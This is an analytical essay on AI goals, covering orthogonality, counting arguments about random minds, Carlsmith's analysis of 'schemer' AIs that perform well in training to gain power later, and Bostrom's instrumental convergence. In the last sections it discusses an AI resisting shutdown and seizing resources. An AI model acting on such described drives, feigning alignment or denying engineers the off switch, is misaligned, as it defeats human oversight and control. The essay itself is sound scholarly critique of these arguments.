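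Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and that a flame in a closed room went out when the air could hold no more of it. Suppose they had built an intelligent machine to remove phlogiston from the air. The machine studies chemistry and discovers that there is no phlogiston, and that the flame goes out because it has used up oxygen. It could stop, since there is nothing to remove. It could pump in oxygen, since that produces what the chemists would have called phlogiston-free air. Or it could ask what they wanted the air for, and help them breathe. Learning chemistry isn't enough to determine which of these is its real goal.

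Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, uses obsolete concepts like phlogiston to argue that an AI's goal would not stay fixed as it learned:

1. An agent understands its goal in terms of its beliefs about the world.
2. An AI that keeps learning will change those beliefs in ways that nobody can predict.
3. So its understanding of its goal will also change in ways that nobody can predict.

Totschnig doesn't think precise definitions would prevent this, so he rejects Petersen's exception for simple goals. Even the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and scientists could turn out to be wrong about any of them. He compares the AI's problem to the long debate about how to interpret an old constitution.

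Many discoveries make no practical difference to a goal, though. People kept drinking water after learning that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. An AI with a new theory of matter could probably still recognise a paperclip, whereas the phlogiston machine had a problem because nothing in the world matched its central concept. Totschnig's argument is stronger for abstract goals such as serving humanity. Bostrom accepts that an AI's understanding of such a goal would change. He hopes that designers can make the change benign, but says that how to do this is an open question.

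Totschnig also argues, incontrovertibly in his view, that a generally intelligent AI would know that a goal needs the support of some value, so it would adopt only goals that it considered valid. This has the same gap as the argument from moral realism, because an AI could understand what philosophers require of a valid goal without caring whether its own goal qualified.

Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling a superintelligence are unfounded. The reassuring conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI that gave up paperclips might adopt an equally destructive goal. Reflection might also leave it with no workable goal. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* argues that a superintelligent AI might be unable to act at all because of conflicts between the goals it might adopt.

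### Neither independent nor identical

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals the same. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that learning doesn't affect. She rejects the strong form of orthogonality, Yudkowsky's claim about efficiency. She also rejects the opposite of orthogonality, the view that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases, which she calls the Diagonality Thesis.

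One of her arguments, based on problems like the phlogiston machine's, is that some goals fit some levels of intelligence better than others, because she knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from an old theory of what exists into a new one. Paperclips, for example, seem to matter most at around the human level. An ant has no concept of a paperclip, and a superintelligence might find the concept an awkward way to divide up the world.

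Another argument is that more intelligent agents should have more consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and after three swaps it would have its original fruit and three pence less. More intelligent agents should be better at avoiding such losses. This links intelligence to goals, but only weakly, because an agent can be perfectly consistent whether it ranks cruelty first or last.

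Taylor also argues that behaviour doesn't reveal where an agent's beliefs end and its values begin. Imagine two farmers deciding what to plant. Rice grows only in wet years and millet only in dry ones:

| | Chance of a wet year | Value of rice | Value of millet | Expected value of planting rice | Expected value of planting millet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer A | 50% | 4 | 3 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
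| Farmer B | 80% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 | 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 |

Both plant rice, although B likes millet much more than A does. Taylor reasons that if a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values like this, and beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, then values probably do too. She rightly considers this weaker than her argument about consistency. An observer could tell the farmers apart by offering each a free sack of either grain, as long as the value of a sack doesn't depend on the weather. Even if no observer could ever tell them apart, it wouldn't follow that becoming more intelligent would change what either farmer wanted.

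Taylor's arguments therefore count mainly against the strong form of the thesis. She thinks they also cast some doubt on whether every combination of goal and intelligence is possible, but this is harder to show, because an awkward combination can still exist. Her rough guess is that goals and intelligence are three degrees away from converging completely, though she isn't sure what question this answers. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that aligning AI would matter as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences ended up with the same values.

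### Convergence without kindness

Even if AIs all ended up with the same values, those values might not be kind. The philosopher Nick Land, whose work inspired Taylor's essay, expects advanced AIs to converge on the single goal of becoming more intelligent. He thinks that things useful for reaching other goals, such as survival, resources, efficiency and above all greater intelligence, become goals in themselves. Even without hating anyone, an AI bent on becoming more intelligent could want the land and electricity that people depend on.

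*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends a version of this view but denies that intelligence brings human morality. It argues that a paperclip maximiser would be at a disadvantage against rivals that pursued power more directly, because it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant as its theories of the world changed. This disadvantage might be small, since a paperclip maximiser would also try to become more intelligent to help it make paperclips. In Christiano's model of two projects racing for control, a 5% loss of productivity barely changed the odds. The disadvantage could add up over a long series of contests, but the essay concedes that an AI with a pointless goal might need to win only once if it could then stop any rival from emerging.

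## What it means to pick a mind at random

Intelligence may push an agent's goals one way or another, but nobody has shown that it settles them. Predicting what an unfamiliar mind will want therefore takes some idea of how likely each goal is. Optimists say that pessimists have never supplied one. Their objection, which Byrnes gives to a fictional optimist in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, goes like this at full strength:

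1. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, then high intelligence is no reason to expect ruthlessness.
2. Ruthlessness is a very specific combination of traits.
3. A specific prediction needs evidence, and nobody can get out of providing it by calling ruthlessness the "default".
4. The minds that people have actually met, humans and LLMs, are evidence against it.

So someone who believes in orthogonality has no more reason to expect a ruthless mind than a kind one.

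The point that ruthlessness is a specific trait is a good reply to anyone who goes straight from "any goal is possible" to "AI will probably be ruthless". But a pessimist can argue that kindness is specific too. A kind mind has to care about people rather than staples or prime numbers, and want what is good for them rather than the largest possible number of smiles. Which trait is rarer depends on which minds count as possible and how much weight each one gets.

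### Four ways to draw a mind

Byrnes's dirt clod belongs to the widest class, all physical objects. A random object from this class will almost certainly not be ruthless, but that has no bearing on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion billion objects include ten that could run a company, and that only those ten can be ruthless. The chance that a random object is ruthless is practically zero whether one of the ten is ruthless or nine are. But the chance for a random object *that could run a company* is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. Byrnes mentioned the dirt clod partly to make this point. An AI that can run a company for years is not a random object, and something has to explain how it finds actions that work.

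The class of all algorithms is narrower, but most of its members are useless. They also can't all be equally likely, because there are infinitely many possible programs, and giving each the same probability above zero would make the total infinite instead of 1. A neural network of a fixed size is easier to handle. Its behaviour depends on a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and engineers set these at random before training starts. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that these random parameters would land close to those of a trained language model and behave almost exactly like it. For a tiny model with 31 million parameters, the chance was about one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Choosing parameters at random without training them will therefore not produce a mind,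 whether kind or ruthless.

Pessimists have usually talked about random goals. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that people see as worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to want a diverse civilisation of conscious beings. Suppose someone picks a goal from a long list that includes "maximise staples" and "calculate pi", with each goal equally likely. The goal will probably not mention people, so a mind with that goal will be indifferent to them. Goals of hurting people will be about as rare as goals of helping them.

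A utility function can also be generated at random by giving every possible outcome its own random number. If two outcomes are identical except that a stranger recovers from an illness in one and dies in the other, they will almost certainly get different numbers, so this mind is not indifferent to the stranger. It is equally likely to prefer the recovery or the death. Over 20 separate pairs like this, the chance that it prefers the recovery every time is about one in a million, and the chance that it prefers the death every time is the same. Its preferences about people follow no pattern, so it is neither kind nor cruel. Some theorems about agents with most reward functions start from distributions of this sort, so the agents they describe are similarly strange.

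In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges objects that nobody samples from "minds in general", and compares the pessimists' reasoning to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution didn't have to find each protein from scratch, because it could modify ones that already worked. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. AI developers also start from what they have, mainly human data and earlier systems. This is a strong objection to the idea that a real AI will have a randomly generated goal. It doesn't show that small steps lead to good results, since evolution also produced snake venom. Gyges is also wrong to suggest that pessimists have no other reason for their confidence, because Byrnes bases his on how training works.

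### The minds people have met

The optimist in the dialogue chooses the class of minds seen so far, and says that close to 100% of them are not ruthless sociopaths. Psychologists have tried to measure how common a similar trait, psychopathy, is in humans. This personality disorder typically includes shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a disregard for social and moral norms. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults, leaving out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. In studies that used the PCL-R, the standard assessment, the figure was 1.2%.

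The two figures differ because they come from different tests. An assessor scores the PCL-R's 20 items using an interview and the person's records, and someone usually needs at least 30 points out of 40 to count as a psychopath. Its designers developed it in prisons, and it gives weight to things like juvenile delinquency, so it may miss a callous person who has never been in trouble. Other studies used questionnaires, and two of them classified students as psychopaths if they scored 3 or more on at least half of 16 items. Sanz-García and colleagues also found higher rates among men and in samples from companies and other organisations. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions estimates as high as 21% for some groups. Much of the research also treats psychopathy as a matter of degree, in which case any percentage depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

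So the optimist should say "95% to 99%" instead of "close to 100%", at least for the mostly Western populations in these studies.

The better rejoinder is that a personality test doesn't measure what ordinary people do when nothing stops them. A commenter on Byrnes's dialogue argued that people who are not sociopaths are often ruthless once they have a lot of power, and pointed to farm animals and to species that people liked but wiped out anyway. Another reader thought this was good news, because if people are that ruthless and society still works, laws and norms must be very effective and might restrain AIs too. The first commenter replied that laws barely restrain human sociopaths, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find ways around them. Both assumed that people's good behaviour depends partly on outside constraints. If so, people who live among police, neighbours and rivals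 of roughly equal strength are a poor guide to how a mind with no equals would behave.

The sample is also much smaller than it looks. The eight billion people in it aren't independent draws, because they share the same basic brain design, including social instincts that, as Byrnes points out, evolution specifically selected for. LLMs learned from those people's writing, so much of their decency comes from the same source. The optimist also leaves out cats, which most people would say have minds and which torment mice. Even a larger sample wouldn't remove Byrnes's original worry that a mind built differently may not resemble the minds sampled.

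### Equal shares of what?

People who weight possible minds equally are using the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the rule works well for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often. Applying the rule to every angle at which a die could come to rest would imply that dice should often balance on a corner.

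A well-known puzzle about a cube factory shows the problem clearly. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the faces of these cubes have an area of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. The answers differ even though we have the same information about the factory in each case.

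The same thing happens with minds. In this invented example, a mind can have one of ten goals. One is to help people, one is to hurt them, and eight concern objects such as staples.

| What gets an equal share | Kind | Cruel | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten goals | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Each of the three attitudes to people | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each goal, after splitting "help people" into 91 goals, one for each town the AI might help | 91% | 1% | 8% |

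The first row suits the pessimist, and the second suits the optimist who says that an arbitrary mind is as likely to be kind as anything else. The third is silly only because nobody has a reason to divide the possibilities that way, and the divisions in the other two rows need a reason as well.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed ruling out some of these choices by applying the principle only to whatever explains the rest. If a worker sets the length of each cube with a dial, and the length determines the area and volume, we should assign equal probabilities to lengths. For AI, this raises the question of whether a system's goals explain its behaviour. Belrose and Pope, who don't accept Huemer's view, think that goals mostly don't. In their view, an AI learns many habits for different situations, and "goal" is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour.

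They give the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. The system contains something that looks like a goal, but searching through more plans wouldn't make it blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. It would find plans that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI has a slot for a random goal, but it is less convincing as a claim about every AI. Carlsmith, whose own argument they were criticising, replied that a person books a flight to New York because they want to go there, and that this goal explains the booking perfectly well. If future AIs plan as people do, goals will explain some of their behaviour too.

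### Counting schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the best-known use of a counting argument. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose engineers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, it needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and it would still collect the coins because doing well now helps it gain power later. In that sense, there are far more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well.

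According to the *strict* counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, this means that training will probably produce a schemer. The argument assumes that every high-scoring model is equally likely, which he doesn't think is justified. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Training may likewise favour one type of model. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that nobody can build a car because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

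He also shows how quickly selection could overcome a huge imbalance. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the number of goals that remain. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. The ratio is invented, and the calculation works only if training favors non-schemers. Rewarding good scores won't remove a schemer that scores as well as an honest model. But a schemer might score worse, because it has to put effort into plotting that an honest model can put into the task.

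Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy* counting argument. He argues that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good account of why training would avoid it. He wouldn't say the same of a model that does well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar motive. He admits that this version of the argument is "unprincipled and informal". Drawing on other arguments as well, he estimates about a 25% chance that training a somewhat better than human, goal-directed AI with today's basic methods would produce a schemer.

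Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less. They mainly argue that the counting argument for scheming would also show that neural networks can't learn. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are many more ways to fail on new examples than to get them right, so by the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit.

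They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on only 992 problems, so a table of answers could match all of those and contain anything for the remaining 99.99 million or more. Almost all the tables that match the training problems are wrong nearly everywhere else, but the network learned to add. Bad networks are possible too, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that got the training examples almost perfectly right but did no better than chance on new ones. Those networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

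This convincingly refutes the strict argument, but it is less clear whether it also defeats the hazy one. Carlsmith answered that, before anyone had seen the evidence, it would have been reasonable to give a substantial chance to networks overfitting. Suppose that Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess for where he ate on Saturday. Now suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but this is hardly a reason to change the guess about his dinner.

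Carlsmith wrote that anyone using the success of neural networks as evidence against scheming would have to identify what training selects for in networks that learn properly, and show that schemers lack it. That isn't easy, because a schemer also handles new situations competently and pursues the same goal in all of them. He added that people often assign roughly equal probabilities when they know very little. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, nobody should be confident that it is Mortimer Snodgrass, even though nobody set up the town to give each resident an equal chance of being the murderer. Belrose and Pope don't offer another account of such cases.

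Another reader objected that networks avoid overfitting because people worked out how to prevent it. Early attempts at training presumably went wrong, and researchers kept the methods that worked. Nobody has done the same for scheming, so the success of those methods doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable. The objection is only partly right. Scherlis and Belrose describe an experiment in which researchers skipped normal training and guessed parameters at random until they found a network that fitted the examples. On very simple tasks, these networks did about as well on new examples as normally trained ones. So some of the resistance to overfitting comes from the networks themselves, although people chose their design.

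The objection is stronger as a point about feedback. Researchers can easily detect overfitting by testing the network on examples held back from training. A schemer would pass this test, since it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking. Researchers could therefore remove overfitting by trial and error, but this may not work for scheming.

None of this justifies a 0.1% probability of scheming, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't show that scheming is rare. To argue that it is rare, Belrose and Pope rely on claims about what training favours. They say, for instance, that networks tend to learn functions for which small changes in input produce small changes in output, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. That could be important evidence, but it is about training, and they present it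 only briefly.

### Weighting minds by simplicity

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought that the overfitting parody failed for another reason: it counted the wrong things. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, but countless wiggly curves do. Now count programs instead of curves. In this invented example, every program is 20 bits long:

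- Drawing the line takes 5 bits. The program ignores the other 15, so they can be anything, and 2^15 = 32,768 programs draw the line.
- Drawing any one of the wiggly curves takes 18 bits. That leaves 2 free, so 2^2 = 4 programs draw each curve.

Even if there are 1,000 such curves, only 4,000 programs draw one of them. A program picked at random from all those that fit the data will draw the straight line about 89% of the time. Giving every program an equal chance therefore makes some curves much more likely than others, and it favours the straight line, which is the one that generalises.

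The general rule is that a pattern's weight is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the main alternative to equal weighting, and real networks seem to follow something like it. Scherlis and Belrose changed the parameters of trained networks in various directions and measured how far they could go before the behaviour changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate how much of parameter space each network's behaviour occupied. Overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that learned properly. They think training works largely because simple behaviour takes up more of the space, which makes training more likely to land on it. They doubt that training picks networks in exact proportion to the size of these regions.

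If simplicity is measured by program length, it depends on the programming language. A language with a one-letter command for "paperclips" would make paperclips a very simple goal. Carlsmith therefore prefers to count the parameters a network needs. He also warns that people sometimes call an outcome simple when they only mean that it is likely, which makes the argument circular.

It is also unclear which goals a preference for simplicity would favour. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A design that leaves the goal blank, so that whatever random bits are in memory become the goal, has a shorter description than one that specifies helpfulness. On this view, leaving out information produces a random goal, so the counting argument still holds when one reasons from simplicity instead.

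Another commenter wasn't convinced, and pointed to an agent that researchers had trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games fixed this. Astronomically many bizarre goals also fitted the new games, but the agent learned the simple one its trainers wanted. Byrnes answered that this agent couldn't scheme, and that once an AI can, every goal fits the training, because doing well in training is the best way to achieve any of them. He accepted that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide "negligible evidence" for AI doom. His argument therefore applies to AIs that already have long-term goals and are good at deception, and it doesn't show that training will produce such AIs.

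Carlsmith accepts that a schemer's goal could be simpler than a goal like honesty, but thinks the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer saves less than that, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It saves only the extra information needed to make honesty its goal once it has the concept. If the model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them.

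Whether 50 bits is a little or a lot depends on why simplicity matters. If a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, then 50 out of a trillion is negligible. Carlsmith finds this explanation the most convincing. But if the probability of a goal halves with every bit, a goal that takes 50 extra bits is about a quadrillion times less likely. Nobody understands training well enough to say which calculation is closer to the truth, so simplicity doesn't yet give a reliable probability for any particular goal.

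### Neither ruthless nor kind by default

The principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them, supports neither the pessimist's prediction nor the optimist's. A pessimist who argues that an AI probably won't care about people because most possible goals don't involve caring about them is assuming that all goals are equally likely. The optimist is right to reject this assumption. But an optimist who concludes that an unknown mind is as likely to be kind as ruthless is making the same assumption about attitudes, with no better justification. Not knowing a mind's goals is a reason to be unsure what it will do, and saying it has a 50% chance of being kind is already a fairly definite claim.

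Some pessimists fall back on the claim that kind minds are rare under almost any distribution, unless someone deliberately builds human welfare into it. One critic of counting arguments replied that a process can reliably produce something that is extremely rare among the possibilities, and gave legs as an example. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs. Yet evolution repeatedly produces intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful for getting around. This is a good answer to the claim that kindness is hopelessly improbable, but the optimist still has to explain what would lead a process to produce kind minds. Learning from human writing and deliberate training are two candidates.

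The optimist has a stronger case about malice. Wanting people to suffer is as specific as wanting them to flourish, and none of the distributions considered here makes it the likely result. The word "sociopath" can misleadingly suggest a mind that has turned against people, but neither an AI that wanted only staples nor Bostrom's pi calculator would bear them any malice.

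## Why power helps with most goals, and when that would lead to harm

Bostrom's pi calculator could harm people without wishing them any harm. It could calculate more digits with more computers and electricity, and it couldn't calculate any if someone switched it off. So it has a reason to take over computers and power stations and to stop anyone from reaching the off switch. An AI that wanted only staples would have much the same reasons. The pessimists' main reply to the optimist objection is that many different goals, most of them harmless in themselves, lead to the same dangerous behaviour. This argument doesn't require them to show that cruel goals are common.

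The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced AI systems of every kind to have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the AI feels and might resist. Most adults file a tax return because not filing one causes trouble, whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

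### The goals on Bostrom's list

Survival is the most obvious of these goals. An agent that survives can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. But a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

For this reason, Bostrom thinks such an agent would care even more about keeping its final goals unchanged than about surviving. If someone turned a paperclip AI into a staple AI, the world would end up with fewer paperclips. He allows several exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. It might change its goals because it already wants to be more compassionate. It might delete part of its utility function that uses a lot of memory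 and almost never affects a decision. People sometimes change their goals on purpose too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

Better thinking also helps with most goals, but it uses resources, and an agent with access to good advice may not need it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent with ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value intelligence very highly, because intelligence might allow it to shape the whole future.

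Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But whether a technology is better depends on whose goals are at stake. Handloom weavers had good reason to oppose mechanised looms, which made their skills obsolete.

The last item is resources, and Bostrom's boldest claim is that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to acquire them without limit. He argues that it could build spacecraft that copy themselves, and that after it had launched one successfully, further expansion would take very little effort. Even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use the matter and energy of distant stars to calculate better plans and build stronger defences.

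A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. When it has finished, it could count them again, then build better instruments and measure them again, in case it has made a mistake. Suppose the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000, and each round of checks makes it ten times smaller. The first round raises the AI's chance of success by 0.0009, the next by 0.00009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so if the AI gives up nothing by checking, it will never stop. But if each round means giving up even a millionth of the value of success, it will stop after three. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the AI giving up nothing to get the resources it uses for checking, or having nothing better to do with them.

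He also warns that his reasoning may not apply to an agent that has competitors of similar power. Those competitors may already have taken the resources, and he says nobody fully understands the strategic complications they add. The list is therefore more reliable for a superintelligence with no equals than for AIs that have to operate among people, companies and other AIs.

### From useful to catastrophic

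Thorstad thinks that the usual argument runs together three claims of increasing strength. Applied to power, they are:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

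Power can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of getting it. A billion dollars would help almost anyone get what they want, but most people don't try to make that much, because it would take up their lives and they would probably fail. Bostrom ignores this effort and risk when he infers from power's usefulness that agents will pursue it.

An agent would not always seek power, even if power were easy to get. Thorstad, for instance, would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent with several goals may turn down power that would serve one of them but interfere with the others.

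Even agents that pursue power may not pursue much of it. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing as well as impractical. A pessimist can fairly reply that people find it unappealing because of values an AI might not have, but then the prediction depends on the AI's values, when the argument was supposed to work for almost any values.

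Some pessimists argue that engineers will probably give AIs the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree, but says the degree matters. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but would be no threat to anyone. To be willing to disempower humanity, an AI would have to see very little wrong with doing so, or want something so strongly that an achievable amount of it would, in its view, outweigh the harm.

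The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would do this, it said no and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. He takes this as evidence that capable systems won't interpret their instructions so crudely. The answer is good evidence that the chatbot understood the request, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it were acting in the world instead of answering a question. A system could also understand what people want without wanting it too.

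### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin raises a more technical objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, about what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. It seems natural to say that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but that definition doesn't specify what the action should be compared with.

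Doing nothing doesn't always work as the baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal. Suppose that Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing further about his application. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a particular alternative, so that doing nothing *rather than* sending an email promotes Artie's goal.

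The choice of alternative can make a harmless fact sound terrifying. Whatever Brett wants in life, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to avoid Brett unless those are likely to be his only options. Sharadin thinks that the argument about resources has the same flaw:

- Acquiring extreme amounts of resources *rather than none* would promote almost any goal. But this is dangerous only if an AI has to choose between those two options, and people could prevent that by guaranteeing it a moderate amount, perhaps through a basic income.
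- Acquiring extreme amounts *rather than moderate amounts* would be dangerous, but it doesn't promote almost every goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle-class would fail if they became extremely rich.

This is a strong objection to the claim that extreme resources promote *almost any* goal. Bostrom might reply that a million dollars would help slightly even with buying the gum, in case the shop raised its prices. But the benefit would be tiny, as with the 32 paperclips, and almost any drawback to getting the money would outweigh it.

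The objection is weaker against open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. A basic income wouldn't satisfy an AI with that goal, because it could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but would rather not have to pursue them. Pursuing extreme amounts is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure can be more disastrous. This is true for people, and probably for an AI with many rivals, but less so for the AI in Bostrom's argument, which could acquire the resources easily and would have nobody to stop it.

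Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. If Sia wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain she counts promotes her goal. On this view, becoming rich doesn't promote the goal of buying gum, because it doesn't make the world more like one in which the buyer has gum. But buying a train ticket to Paris doesn't promote the goal of being in Paris either, though it is an obvious way to get there. Sharadin notes that defenders of this view usually handle such cases by bringing probability back in, and then they also have to say which alternative they are comparing an action with.

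### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge another item on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent can be rational about means without keeping its final goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up no longer wanting to paint the wall blue.

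It is hard to say when she made a mistake. On the first day she wanted a blue wall and was painting it. On the second day she didn't paint, but she no longer wanted a blue wall. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to do what was required for a goal she had at the time.

A critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she could see that it never would be if she lost interest. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They say that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal as long as it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens. The critic answered that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, no matter when the failure happens, and that keeping the goal is one of those means.

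The critic's reply is more convincing, because the defence seems to excuse too much. Suppose a novelist wants above all to finish a book, but drinks poison tonight for no reason. By the defence's reasoning, she hasn't failed to take the means to any goal she has, because she will have no goals tomorrow. But most people would say that drinking the poison was a very bad choice for someone who wanted to finish her book.

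Some of the disagreement is about how an agent judges its future. For example, an AI might make ten paperclips today and be able to change its goal tonight. Tomorrow it could make ten more paperclips, bake ten cakes, or count to 1,000, and it will score one point for each paperclip, cake or number, depending on its goal then.

| What it does tonight | Total score, using today's goal throughout | Total score, using each day's own goal |
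|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Switches to cakes | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Switches to counting | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |

If the AI judges the future by its present goal, it will keep making paperclips. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have then, it has no reason to prefer making paperclips to making cakes, and it would rather switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve. A commenter on the paper pointed out this second result and thought people would probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals. Humans roughly do this, current AIs seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't.

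Southan found this plausible, but replied that it relies on an assumption about which AIs people will build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover even a completely alien superintelligence. He also agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. The paper denies only that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, and doesn't predict that AIs will give them up. So the argument offers little reassurance about an AI that wants to protect its goals. It also doesn't weaken the case for acquiring resources, since an agent can need resources for a goal it has now.

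### When one agent's power reduces another's

Some kinds of power take nothing away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza. But if one of them insists on anchovies and another refuses to eat them, only one can get their way, so any power one gains over the order is power the other loses. Power is *rivalrous* when it works like this, and Tarsney thinks it must be at least partly rivalrous whenever agents want different things and won't give way.

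An AI can become more powerful without making anyone else less powerful, for example by learning chemistry. If it uses electricity, people can't use that same electricity, although they could build more power stations. Control of the off switch is strictly zero-sum, because either the engineers can shut the AI down against its will or they can't. The AI can therefore secure its own survival only by taking this power away from them. That makes survival a more worrying goal than knowledge, even though both are on Bostrom's list.

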